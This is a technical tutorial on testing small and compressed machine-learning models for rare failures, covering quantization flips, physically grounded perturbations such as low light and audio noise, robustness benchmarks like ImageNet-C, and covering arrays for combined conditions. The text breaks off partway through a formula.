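# Finding rare failures in small and compressed models with synthetic data and perturbations

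## Why small models have failures that ordinary tests miss

Many machine-learning models run on the device that collects the data, such as a phone, a security camera or a sensor bolted to a pump. This keeps private recordings off the network and works where the connection is slow or absent, but the model has to fit on the device. The cheapest devices are microcontrollers, single-chip computers that often have only a few hundred kilobytes of working memory, so their models must be very small. Developers either train a small network from the start or compress a large one, then measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled examples held back from training. A model can score well on this test and still have rare failures, meaning that it fails repeatedly on kinds of input so uncommon that an ordinary test set contains few or no examples of them.

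### Three errors in ten thousand images

Suppose a battery-powered camera watches the entrance of a building and reports whether a person is in view, using a model that stores and computes its numbers as 8-bit integers (INT8). In one image out of 1,000, the low sun shines straight into the lens, and the model gets 30% of those images wrong. A test set of 10,000 images from the same camera then holds about 10 such images and about 3 failures, which lower the accuracy by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 95.00% to 94.97%. In use, a camera that takes a picture every ten seconds takes 8,640 a day and makes two or three of these errors daily on average, all in the minute or two when the sun is in that position.

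Ordinary evaluation is too noisy to detect a change of 0.03 points, or 3 images in 10,000. For *Wake Vision*, a person-detection dataset for microcontrollers, Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) had the validation and test images relabelled by hand. From a sample of 500, they estimate that 2.2% of those labels are still wrong. At that rate, 10,000 test images contain about 220 wrong labels alongside the 3 real failures. Training adds more noise. In *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, Yadav (2026) trained the same small image classifier several times with different random seeds, and its INT8 accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on test folds of some 300 images. The usual pass marks are coarser still. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* give a target of 80% accuracy for person detection in MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for small devices.

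A larger test set built the same way helps only partly, because the way it is built can exclude a condition entirely. By default, the Wake Vision pipeline leaves out images in which the person covers less than 5% of the frame. That is sensible for a doorbell, but a developer whose camera must detect people at the far end of a car park would get no examples of them. Banbury and colleagues also point out that images from the internet tend to be well lit and well framed.

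They therefore score their models separately on slices, subsets of images that share a named condition. Their measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed people and false alarms. Models with an overall accuracy of around 85% scored 0.91 on people close to the camera, 0.85 on dark images and 0.59 on people who cover less than 10% of the frame. They scored 0.71 on images that show only a picture of a person, such as a painting on a wall, which make up 978 of the roughly 55,800 test images. *Proxy Metrics Can Hide Downstream Collapse* (2026) reports a more extreme case from cell microscopy. A quantized model returned empty results on 28 of 33 images in one group and on none of 47 in another, and the pooled figure hid the difference. Slices work well, but somebody has to think of each condition first, and the images have to carry the information needed to select for it.

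### Three kinds of rare failure

A rare condition is a single circumstance that a person can name and under which the model often fails, such as low sun in the lens. Researchers call the affected images an error slice, which *GH-ESD* (2025) describes as a systematic failure on a coherent subset of the data. Automatic emergency braking in cars is one example. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, credits these systems with a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes overall, but suggests that reflective clothing may hide a pedestrian from them. According to the magazine Safety+Health, the institute drove three 2023 vehicles at 25 mph towards a dummy in various clothing, with no road lighting and then with 10 and 20 lux. Later tests by the motoring organisation AAA had more mixed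 results, which AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports as ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the system. These tests don't link the failures to compression, but they do show that a system can perform well on average and still fail seriously in one condition, and that the failure is easy to reproduce once somebody has thought to test for it.

In a rare combination, each circumstance is common and harmless alone, and the model fails only when they coincide. Suppose 5% of the camera's images show dusk, 5% show rain and 2% show a person under an umbrella. The test set of 10,000 images then has 500, 500 and 200 of these, enough to check each one. If the three are independent, they coincide in one image out of 20,000, so a test set of this size contains 0.5 such images on average. Good results on dusk, rain and umbrellas separately therefore don't show whether the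 model works on the combination. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method for finding and explaining error slices, gives a related example from Waterbirds, a dataset that places birds on land or water backgrounds. A model mistook landbirds on water for waterbirds, and the errors required several visual concepts together, not just the background.

The remaining kind of failure affects a single input and may have no identifiable condition behind it. A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and the border between two regions is a decision boundary. Compression shifts this boundary slightly, so an input that lay just on one side can end up on the other. The compressed model then gives a different answer from the original, which is called a flip. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows two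 handwritten 4s that the original network classified correctly and its quantized version classified as a 9 and a 6. Flips are rare in ordinary test sets. For three pairs of original and 8-bit models, the paper lists 5, 9 and 62 flips among 10,000 test images. A flip is not necessarily a new error, since the original model may have been the one that was wrong.

These kinds of failure overlap in practice. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, found that flips tend to occur where the two highest output probabilities are close, and become more frequent when the test images differ from the training images. Poor light can bring the scores for "person" and "no person" closer together, so a rare condition like this would also produce boundary flips.

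### How compression changes an answer

Quantization means storing and computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. The original model usually works with 32-bit floating-point numbers, whereas an 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. The standard conversion is

q = round(x/s) + z

Here x is the original number, s is the step between neighbouring levels, z is the zero point (the integer that stands for 0) and q is the integer the device stores. The device approximates x as s × (q − z). For values between 0 and 6 and integers from −128 to 127, the step is 6/255, or about 0.024, and the zero point is −128, so 0 becomes −128 and 6 becomes 127. If the values lie evenly around zero, z can be 0, which gives the simpler form that Hu and colleagues use.

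Quantization rounds values within a chosen range, moving each by at most half a step. It clips values outside the range to the nearest end, which can change them more. Developers commonly set the ranges for a whole network using a sample of typical images, so an unusual image can produce larger internal values that are clipped, an error that tests on typical images would not reveal.

Suppose the last layer of the camera's original model gives "person" a score of 3.12 and "no person" a score of 3.09, so the camera reports a person. With a step of 0.1 and a zero point of 0, the first score becomes round(31.2) = 31 and the second becomes round(30.9) = 31, so both now stand for 3.1. The software must break the tie by a fixed rule, often by taking the class that comes first in its list. If "no person" comes first, the camera reports an empty scene. A step of 0.1 is not unusually coarse, since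 256 levels give that step when the scores span 25.5 units.

Scores of 3.12 and 1.40 would have become 31 and 14, leaving the answer unchanged. In a real network, though, the earlier layers also round, so the scores have already drifted by the last layer. If 3.12 has drifted to 3.04 by then, it becomes 30, and the wrong class wins with 31, without any tie.

Three other methods make models smaller, and developers often combine them with quantization.

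- Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least to the output, for instance by setting every weight below a threshold to zero. It can also take out whole neurons, filters or layers, which saves computation as well as storage.
- Weight clustering sorts the weights into a small number of groups, often with the k-means algorithm, and gives all the weights in a group the same value. The file then needs only a short table of those values and an index for each weight, which takes four bits if there are 16 groups.
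- Distillation trains a new, smaller network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the large one (the teacher). The two can agree closely on the training examples and still differ on unusual inputs that those examples did not cover.

### Inputs for testing and inputs for training

To find rare failures without waiting for them, a tester has to make the missing inputs. A perturbation changes an existing input in a controlled way, with a known effect on the correct answer. If the tester halves the brightness of a photograph of a person, for example, the label is still correct. Synthetic data come from a renderer, a simulator or a generative model instead of a sensor. They are useful when nobody has a photograph of the condition to perturb, but somebody has to check that the scene is plausible and its label is right.

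Augmentation means adding perturbed or synthetic examples to the training data. The same darkened photograph can be used for testing or for augmentation, but not for both at once, because a correct answer on an image the model has trained on is weak evidence that it will classify new images correctly.

Evidence about using synthetic images for training also does not carry over to using them for testing. Yadav trained a small classifier for six types of scene with and without an extra training stage on 5,928 rendered images, and tested both versions on real photographs. With all the real training data available, the rendered images changed INT8 accuracy by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +1.5, so there was no detectable gain. The experiment measured the effect of training on average accuracy, which leaves open whether rendered scenes can expose failures that photographs miss.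 Yadav also traced the rendered images back to only 23 camera placements, about 258 images for each. Such a set covers far fewer situations than its size suggests, which matters for both training and testing.

### Limits on the model and limits on the tester

A small model's limited capacity and precision affect the failures it has, while slow and restricted access to the device affects how many of those failures testers find. It helps to keep these two constraints separate because they call for different remedies.

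Training lowers the average error, so a condition that appears in one image out of 1,000 has little influence on the result, and a small network has few parameters to spare for it. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 90 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. As networks in one family grew from 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters, accuracy rose from 10% to 53% on the five hardest classes and from 78% to 94% on the five easiest. The smallest and largest networks also made errors on partly different images. Of the images that at least one of them misclassified, 35% were misclassified by both. If the smallest network had made all of the largest one's errors plus others of its own, the figure would have been 42%.

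Alnemari and colleagues seem right to conclude that developers must validate a model at the size they will deploy. They also claim that a compressed model loses its rare classes first, but their experiment did not test this. They trained every network from scratch and compressed none, and CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in each class, so its hard classes are not rare.

The tester's first difficulty is time. Each run of a model on one input is a query. At 0.2 seconds per query, the camera needs 33 minutes to process 10,000 images. If low-sun images appear at their natural rate, it must process a million images to get 1,000 of them, which takes more than two days. A query time of 0.2 seconds is realistic, though devices differ widely. Yadav measured 0.15 seconds per image on the ESP32-S3 microcontroller and 1.8 seconds for the same model on another, the RP2040. *Is Low Power Enough?*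 (2026) reports 14.4 seconds for an INT8 object detector on one low-power chip and 94 milliseconds on another.

Small boards also have too little memory to hold a large test set. Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems*, tested boards with 128 to 384 KB of working memory and 1 MB of storage, and their person-detection model needed more working memory than the smallest board had. A greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels takes about 9 KB, so a test set of 10,000 takes about 92 MB, and the tester has to send the images to the board in small batches.

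The tester also sees little of what happens inside the model. On an ordinary computer, a search for failures can follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would change the output. Tian and colleagues explain that this is often impossible with a compressed model because the software that runs it usually returns only the final result, integer weights have no defined gradient, and access to internal values on a phone or a special chip may depend on the vendor. In those cases, the tester can only submit an image and read the scores.

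Testers can avoid much of the delay by running the compressed model on a desktop computer, but the computer's arithmetic may differ from the chip's. Yadav found that the desktop software used for scoring did not reproduce TensorFlow Lite's reference integer calculations. The ESP32-S3 chip matched them only after Yadav corrected a memory error in the vendor's code.

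## Choosing perturbations and setting their severity

A perturbation helps to find rare failures only if it imitates something that can happen to the device, so the tester starts by listing the conditions in which the device will operate. For the camera at the building entrance, these include dusk, low sun, fog, rain on the glass and a slamming door that shakes the mount. The tester then follows the light from the scene through the lens and sensor to the encoded image that the model receives. For each way the signal can degrade, the tester chooses a perturbation and sets its severity levels, in physical units where possible.

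### Following the signal to the model

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into four stages: the environment, the optics and sensor, image processing and encoding, and transfer through the rest of the system. The stage matters because similar-looking damage can have different causes. An image may look blurred because the lens is out of focus, the camera moved during the exposure, or the camera's software smoothed away noise. Defocus varies with distance, motion smears the image along a direction, and smoothing is often uniform. A detector that handles one kind of blur may therefore fail on another.

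For the entrance camera, the list might look like this:

| Stage | Condition | Perturbation | Unit of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Dusk | Less light, with the sensor's noise | Illuminance in lux |
| Environment | Fog | Contrast that falls with distance | Visibility in metres |
| Optics | Rain on the glass | Local distortion and blur | Number and size of drops |
| Optics | Poor focus | Defocus blur | Width of the blur on the sensor |
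| Sensor | Shaking mount | Motion blur | Angle moved during the exposure |
| Encoding | Small image files | JPEG compression | Bytes per image |
| Transfer | Lost data | Missing rows | Share of the image missing |

Existing checklists help a team consider conditions that none of its members have met. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is open-source software for making realistic image perturbations, and its *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists 20 hazards with their causes. Some are easy to forget, such as a camera that switches to black and white at night or one that prints the time over part of the picture.

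CV-HAZOP adapts a hazard analysis method into a checklist for computer vision. Each entry combines a location, a parameter and a guide word. In *Our Annotaed Verison of CV HAZOP Checklist*, the entry for "light sources", "number" and "temporal periodic" describes a scene where the number of lights changes at regular intervals. At the entrance, that could be a parked car with its hazard lights on.

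### What should happen to the answer

For each perturbation, the tester writes down how the answer should behave when the input changes. Software testers call this statement a metamorphic relation. If x is an image, T the perturbation and f the model, the simplest relation is

f(T(x)) = f(x)

meaning that the answer should stay the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define a model's stability as the probability that this equation holds. Checking it requires no labels, so the tester can use thousands of unlabelled pictures from the camera. However, a model that misses a person both before and after the change also satisfies the equation. Where labels exist, the tester should compare both answers with them.

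Whether the model's answer should change depends on what the perturbation does to the label. Suppose a photograph shows a person near the left edge. Darkening it slightly leaves the person visible, so the answer should still be "person". Cropping away the left third removes the person, so the answer should change to "no person". A tester who expected the same answer would record a correct response as a failure. If a heavy blur makes the person indistinguishable from a coat stand, the label is undecidable and the tester should leave the image out of the accuracy score. That image can still show whether the model reports high confidence without good evidence.

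Strong perturbations often make it impossible to tell which label is correct. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, omits the highest severity level of a standard set of corrupted images because the damage often hides the object. Asking people to label the perturbed images is a practical way to find the limit. For *LAION-C*, a set of artificially distorted images, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed each image to a participant for 2.5 seconds and asked them to choose one of 16 classes. They collected 11,400 answers from 19 people. A small team could show 50 images per level to three colleagues and stop raising the severity when the colleagues no longer agree on the labels.

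Detectors also report where an object is, so a perturbation that moves the object must move its label too. Becker and colleagues warn about a standard distortion that stretches parts of the image but leaves the reference boxes in place. The measured loss then includes label errors as well as the model's own. The crowd-counting benchmark *CrowdCC* (2026) marks the corruptions that need adjusted labels.

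### Why level 3 has no fixed meaning

Many tools number their severity levels from 1 to 5, but the levels are not comparable between perturbations. Becker and colleagues measured the levels of one widely used set with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the perturbed image with the original, pixel by pixel. A lower PSNR means a larger change. At level 3, Gaussian noise gave 15.8 decibels (dB), Gaussian blur 22.9 dB and JPEG compression 26.7 dB. JPEG compression at level 5 changed the pixels less than Gaussian noise did at level 1. The stretching distortion became weaker by this measure between level 2 (12.8 dB) and level 3 (18.7 dB).

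PSNR measures how much the pixels change, not how hard the image is to recognise, so it doesn't solve the problem. Brightening a whole photograph can greatly lower its PSNR without hiding anything. Severity in a physical unit is more useful because the tester can compare it with conditions at the site.

NRTK's *Simulating Your First Operational Risk*, for example, expresses camera shake as an angle and illustrates light, medium and heavy shake with 0.0003, 0.0005 and 0.001 radians. Suppose the entrance camera has a 60-degree field of view and takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide. Each pixel then covers about 0.00055 radians, so heavy shake spreads a point over roughly 1.8 pixels. If the software shrinks the picture to 96 pixels wide for the model, the same shake covers only 0.09 of a pixel and has almost no effect. A tester who applied a 1.8-pixel blur to the small picture would make the shake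 20 times too strong.

The tester should apply each perturbation at the stage where it occurs, before any later resizing or compression. Severity levels should run from ordinary conditions to the worst plausible at the site. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* also recommends deciding before the test how large a drop in performance is acceptable, so that the tester doesn't choose a limit just because the model meets it.

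### Low light

Low light shows why the stage matters. A sensor counts photons, and the count varies randomly even when the scene is constant. If a pixel detects L photons on average, the standard deviation of the count is sqrt(L). The electronics add read noise with a standard deviation of r, in the same units. Independent noise adds as squares, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

SNR = L / sqrt(L + r²)

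With L = 400 and r = 5, the ratio is 400 / sqrt(425), or 19.4. At one sixteenth of the light, L is 25 and the ratio falls to 25 / sqrt(50), or 3.5.

Dividing every pixel of a finished photograph by 16 also darkens it, but divides the signal and the noise by the same amount, so their ratio stays at 19.4.

| Light | Photons per pixel | SNR of a new photograph | SNR of the bright photograph after darkening |
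|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 400 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| 1/2 | 200 | 13.3 | 19.4 |
| 1/4 | 100 | 8.9 | 19.4 |
| 1/8 | 50 | 5.8 | 19.4 |
| 1/16 | 25 | 3.5 | 19.4 |

Dividing the values in an 8-bit file by 16 and rounding leaves 17 possible values instead of 256, which removes detail that a real sensor might have kept. Cameras also store brightness on a curve, typically with an exponent of 1/2.2. Cutting the light to one sixteenth therefore reduces a stored value to about 28% of the original, while dividing the stored value by 16 imitates cutting the light to about 1/450.

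Many cameras amplify a weak signal, so a picture taken at dusk may look fairly bright but grainy. A model can pass a test on dark, clean images and still fail on grainy ones like this. The brightness perturbation described in OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial* halves an image's brightness when its factor is 0.5, which is a reasonable way to test exposure but a poor way to simulate dusk.

A closer imitation takes four steps:

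1. Undo the brightness curve, so that pixel values are proportional to light.
2. Scale the values to the photon counts expected at the chosen light level.
3. Replace each count with a random draw from a Poisson distribution with that mean, then add Gaussian read noise.
4. Apply the camera's own rounding, amplification, processing, compression and resizing.

The tester can take L and r from the sensor's data sheet or estimate them from repeated photographs of an evenly lit grey card. The starting image should be well lit because its own noise carries over into the darkened version. Starting from L = 400, these steps give a signal-to-noise ratio of 11.0 at half the light, compared with 13.3 for a new photograph. At one sixteenth of the light, the starting image's noise has little effect, and both ratios are about 3.5.

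If the camera averages blocks of 4 by 4 pixels to make the model's input, the noise falls by a factor of 4 and the signal-to-noise ratio at one sixteenth of the light rises from 3.5 to 14.1. Adding the noise after resizing would skip this reduction and make the test far too hard.

Some recent benchmarks model these effects. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduces RAW-Bench, which corrupts the sensor's unprocessed output, and notes that most earlier benchmarks altered processed images.

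### Noise in audio and motion signals

Audio testers usually express severity as the ratio of speech power to noise power, in decibels. If Ps is the power of the speech and Pn that of the noise recording, they multiply the noise by

k = sqrt(Ps / (Pn × 10^(SNR/10)))

and add it to the speech. When the two powers are equal and the target is 5 dB, k = sqrt(1 / 3.16), or 0.56. At −10 dB, the noise has to be louder than the speech and k is 3.16.

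The result depends on how the tester measures Ps. Suppose a spoken word fills 0.4 seconds of a one-second clip, and the rest is silent. Averaged over the whole clip, the power is 4 dB lower than during the word, so a mixture labelled 5 dB has a ratio of 9 dB while the person is speaking. *Normalise or condition?* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring Ps only over the parts of the clip within 30 dB of the loudest.

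Lin and colleagues tested small networks that recognise ten spoken commands on board a drone. The rotors produce a roughly constant level of noise at the microphone, so they fixed the noise and scaled the speech to give signal-to-noise ratios from 20 dB down to −15 dB. A network trained on clean speech recognised 98% of clean clips, 61% at 0 dB and 16% at −15 dB. It also classified every clip of pure rotor noise as a word.

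Microphone gain needs its own perturbation, because changing the volume of the whole recording leaves the SNR unchanged. With the speech at 0 dB, Lin and colleagues changed the gain by up to 20 dB in either direction. With ordinary audio features, a network with 349,000 parameters lost up to 6.6 points of accuracy, and one with 57,000 parameters lost 27. A test on the larger network would have badly underestimated the smaller one's loss of accuracy.

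The type of noise matters as much as its level. *Oído* (2026) describes a speech recogniser on a five-dollar microcontroller. At 5 dB, car noise raised its word error rate by less than 0.3 points, while cafeteria noise, which contains other voices, raised it by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Background speech can also change the correct answer if someone says a command word, so the tester has to check what the noise recording contains.

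Other recent test sets cover different parts of the problem:

- *Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Robust and Efficient Keyword Spotting* (2026) mixes Google's Speech Commands recordings with everyday noise at five levels from −10 to 10 dB. This makes 169,695 clips for each noisy environment, which would take more than nine hours at 0.2 seconds per query.
- *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) adds echo from real rooms. It groups the rooms by reverberation time, the time that a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, in ranges from 0.2 to 1.3 seconds.
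- *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) avoids digital mixing. Its 900 laboratory recordings capture a loudspeaker playing words at 35 to 65 dB while another plays noise at 60 dB.

By contrast, *AdaKWS* (2025) gives only a parameter value for its Gaussian noise. A small network's accuracy fell from 71% to 41% as this value rose from 0.01 to 0.03, but a developer cannot relate these numbers to a noisy kitchen without knowing how loud the speech was.

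For motion sensors, *Bio-Inspired Self-Supervised Learning for Wrist-worn Accelerometer Data* (2026) bases severity on measured sensor noise. It describes five levels as 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 9 times the typical noise, with SNRs of about 27, 21, 15, 9 and 3 dB. The model's scores stayed broadly stable down to 15 dB and fell substantially only at 3 dB.

Each 6 dB drop doubles the added noise, which fits reading the multiples (0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the typical level) as added noise. If so, the total noise is about 1.1, 1.4, 2.2, 4.1 and 8.1 times the typical level, because the recordings already contain one unit of sensor noise and the squares of independent noise levels add. The mildest test is therefore milder than labelled.

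Motion sensors can also lose a channel or have two channels swapped. *Channel-Free Human Activity Recognition via Inductive-Bias-Aware Fusion Design* (2026) varies the share of missing or shuffled channels from 0 to 1. In some tests each channel's description moves with its signal, and in others the description stays in place and becomes wrong. The first kind of test represents a new sensor layout that the developer may know about, and the second represents a wiring mistake that the developer may not have noticed.

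### ImageNet-C and its successors

Much current practice in image testing goes back to ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 test conditions.

To summarise the results, they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a reference. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at level s, its corruption error is

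CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. If a model has error rates of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on fog and AlexNet has 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the model's corruption error for fog is 250 / 350, or 71%.

In their tests, SqueezeNet, a network designed to have very few parameters, made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (41.8% against 43.5%) but had a worse mCE, at 104.4. Its corruption error for JPEG compression was 134, so someone choosing between the two networks by clean accuracy would pick the worse one for a device that compresses its images heavily.

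A lower mCE can also come from better accuracy on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. The newer ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, but robustness had hardly changed since AlexNet by the relative measure.

Later work has extended the list or questioned what it measures. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses ImageNet-C-bar, which adds ten corruptions. Becker and colleagues' COCO-Degradation applies 59 operations to photographs for object detection, including 16 that imitate failures of real cameras and systems. PerturbationDrive (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) offers more than 30 perturbations for testing driver-assistance systems.

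Li and colleagues argue that models trained on huge collections of web images have already seen blur, noise and compression, so a good score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that they can handle something new. Their replacement, LAION-C, has six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures. They tuned the severity levels so that accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to chance.

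This criticism matters less to a developer who wants to know whether a camera works in fog. Fog remains a useful test even if the training data contained it, whereas an entrance camera will never capture a picture made of tiles. LAION-C is more useful for judging how a model might respond to conditions nobody has listed, although success on artificial distortions doesn't guarantee success on natural ones.

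### Running a test with the Natural Robustness Toolkit

NRTK (2026) is a Python package that includes many of these perturbations. Kitware develops it with support from the US government's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and released the stable version 1.0 on April 30. The package simulates effects that arise before the sensor, such as haze and turbulent air; in the sensor, such as noise and resolution; and after it, such as compression. For several of these it uses pyBSM, a physical model of how a camera forms an image. A tester can, for instance, change the lens aperture or pixel size to estimate how a different camera would affect the detector.

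RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026), in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, demonstrate a complete test on one aerial photograph and a small object detector. They first run the detector on the unchanged photograph and use its detections (5 people, 15 cars, 1 motorcycle and 2 trucks) as the reference. They score how well new detections match the reference using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. Before degrading the photograph, they run the test with haze set to zero and check that the score is exactly 1. This check can catch errors in the test software, such as swapped colour channels or misplaced boxes.

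RichardWebster and Veenhuis then raise the haze in 30 steps from 0 to 2.7. The score falls almost in a straight line and reaches zero at about 2.5, with small objects disappearing before medium-sized ones. They attribute part of the pattern to a depth map that makes the haze thickest near the horizon, but the code they print doesn't use a depth map. The haze factor also has no physical unit, so a tester would have to match it to visibility in metres to apply the result to a real site.

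For rain on the lens, RichardWebster and Veenhuis use 15 settings, from 0 to 275 drops. The curve is less regular because the result depends on where the drops fall. A drop that covers the only person in view matters more than ten drops on the sky. All 15 settings use the same random seed, and they recommend repeating the test with several seeds.

Using the detector's own output as the reference tests whether its detections are stable, not whether they are correct. If the detector missed a cyclist in the clean photograph, finding the cyclist in the hazy version would lower the score. A full test needs many photographs with human-checked labels.

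NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes the results as "indicative rather than authoritative". In February 2026, the comparison with real degraded images was still in progress. The documentation also cautions that tests of combined perturbations may not reproduce effects that occur together, because the perturbations are applied one after another. A more immediate problem for the entrance camera is that the list of operational risks includes glare and dirt on the lens but names no NRTK perturbation for either. The toolkit can use a sun-flare effect from another image library, but the tester would have to compare it with real photographs taken in low sun.

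### Missing conditions and misleading averages

Testing with a fixed list of perturbations finds only the kinds of failures that the list's author thought to test for. Lin and colleagues' basic command recogniser gave about one false alarm an hour on rotor noise alone, but 27 an hour on real drone recordings that included other nearby sounds, such as knocks, footsteps and traffic. Testing more levels of rotor noise would not have revealed this. Similarly, a model trained on the listed perturbations can learn to handle them without becoming more robust to others.

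A high average can hide a failure in one of the tested conditions. If the entrance camera scores 95% in seven conditions and 40% in low sun, its average is 88%. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, subtracting the background noise raised average accuracy on short clips from 81.2% to 83.2%, but on continuous rotor noise, false alarms rose from 0.8 to 7.7 an hour at the same decision threshold. Each false alarm could cause a drone to make an unwanted manoeuvre.

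The tester should keep the result for every perturbation and level, break it down by slices, such as near and distant people, and report the lowest score beside the average. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports both the lowest and average scores for motion sensors with five types of simulated fault. Even the lowest score is an average over many inputs, so finding the worst change to one input requires a search.

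## Testing combinations without running them all

On a wet winter evening, low light, rain on the glass and a shaking mount all affect the entrance camera's images at the same time. To find failures that only such a combination causes, the tester must apply several perturbations to the same image. Each added perturbation multiplies the number of settings, so three perturbations with six severity levels each, including a level 0 that leaves the image unchanged, give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 settings.

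| Perturbations applied | Settings |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 1 |
| One | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Two | 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 |
| Three | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 |

A fourth perturbation raises the total to 1,296 settings, and the seven in the entrance camera's table would need 279,936. The tester also has to run many images at each setting. Running 1,000 images at 216 settings takes 216,000 queries, or 12 hours at 0.2 seconds each.

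The order of the perturbations can matter too. Blurring an image removes some of its noise only if the noise was added first. Counting every order separately gives 916 settings for three perturbations. In practice, the path from the scene to the model fixes most of the order. For example, rain distorts the light before the sensor adds noise.

### Covering every pair of conditions

A covering array is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or for any three or more if the tester wants a stricter list. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a small software example. Two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols make eight configurations, but four of them are enough to include every pair. The same arrangement works for dusk, rain and umbrellas at the entrance:

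| Test | Dusk | Rain | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. But no test has all three conditions at once, so the tester would miss a model that fails only on a person under an umbrella in the rain at dusk. Swapping yes and no in the last column would add that combination but drop others.

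If three perturbations each have six levels, numbered from 0 (off) to 5, 36 settings are enough to test every pair of levels for any two perturbations. The tester takes all 36 combinations of the first two levels, a and b, and sets the third to the remainder when a + b is divided by 6. No shorter list is possible, because any two perturbations already have 36 combinations of levels. Of these settings, 20 apply all three perturbations, 15 apply two and one applies none. Because none applies just one, the tester should add the 15 settings that do, to help explain any failure.

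Covering arrays rely on the assumption that most failures need only a few interacting conditions. The evidence for this comes from conventional software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that one or two parameters caused most of the failures in its studies, and that nearly all involved at most six. In a web server that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single value caused roughly 40% of the failures and a pair of values another 30%, while combinations of up to three values accounted for almost 90% in total. NIST therefore recommends testing combinations of four to six factors where high assurance matters, and cautions that even this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

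It is unclear how well this carries over to neural networks. A fault in a conventional program usually appears every time its conditions are met, so one test per combination can reveal it. A neural network fails on some share of the images at each setting, and that share often rises gradually as the perturbations get stronger. The tester therefore needs many images for each row of the array and a minimum acceptable accuracy. If accuracy falls below that minimum on a row with three strong perturbations, the tester still has to find out whether one pair of them caused the failure or the images were too damaged to recognise.

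### The product rule and clean accuracy

Predicting the result of a combination from the results of its parts also saves queries. Suppose the camera's model classifies 90% of images correctly at dusk, 80% with rain on the glass and 70% with a shaking mount. If the perturbations act independently, *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) multiplies these accuracies, which gives a predicted accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for dusk and rain, and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three.

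This is right only if the model makes no errors on clean images. Otherwise each of the three accuracies already includes the clean errors, and the product counts them three times. If c is the clean accuracy and r1, r2 and r3 are the accuracies under each perturbation, the share of originally correct answers that survive the first perturbation is r1/c. The corrected prediction is

c × (r1/c) × (r2/c) × (r3/c) = r1 × r2 × r3 / c²

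With a clean accuracy of 0.95, this gives 0.504 / 0.95², or 0.558. For two perturbations the divisor is c, so 0.72 becomes 0.72 / 0.95, or 0.758. The correction matters most for weaker models. Arif and colleagues test an object detector with a clean score of 82.2%. Even if three perturbations had no effect on it, the uncorrected rule would predict a fall to 0.822³, or 55.5%.

Independence is also a strong assumption, because an image of a small, distant person is likely to fail both in rain and when the mount shakes. Suppose 10% of images fail at dusk, 20% in rain and 30% when the mount shakes, and combining the perturbations causes no new failures. If all the dusk failures are also rain failures, and all the rain failures are also shaking failures, the combined accuracy is 70%. If no image fails under more than one perturbation, it is 40%.

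An accuracy below 40% would show that some images passed all three perturbations separately but failed the combination, which is the kind of rare failure the tester is looking for. An accuracy above 40% doesn't rule out such failures, so the tester should keep the result for every image and list those that fail only in combination.

To check for independence, Arif and colleagues compare the measured accuracies with the predicted ones using a chi-squared test:

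χ² = sum of (measured − predicted)² / [predicted × (1 − predicted) / N]

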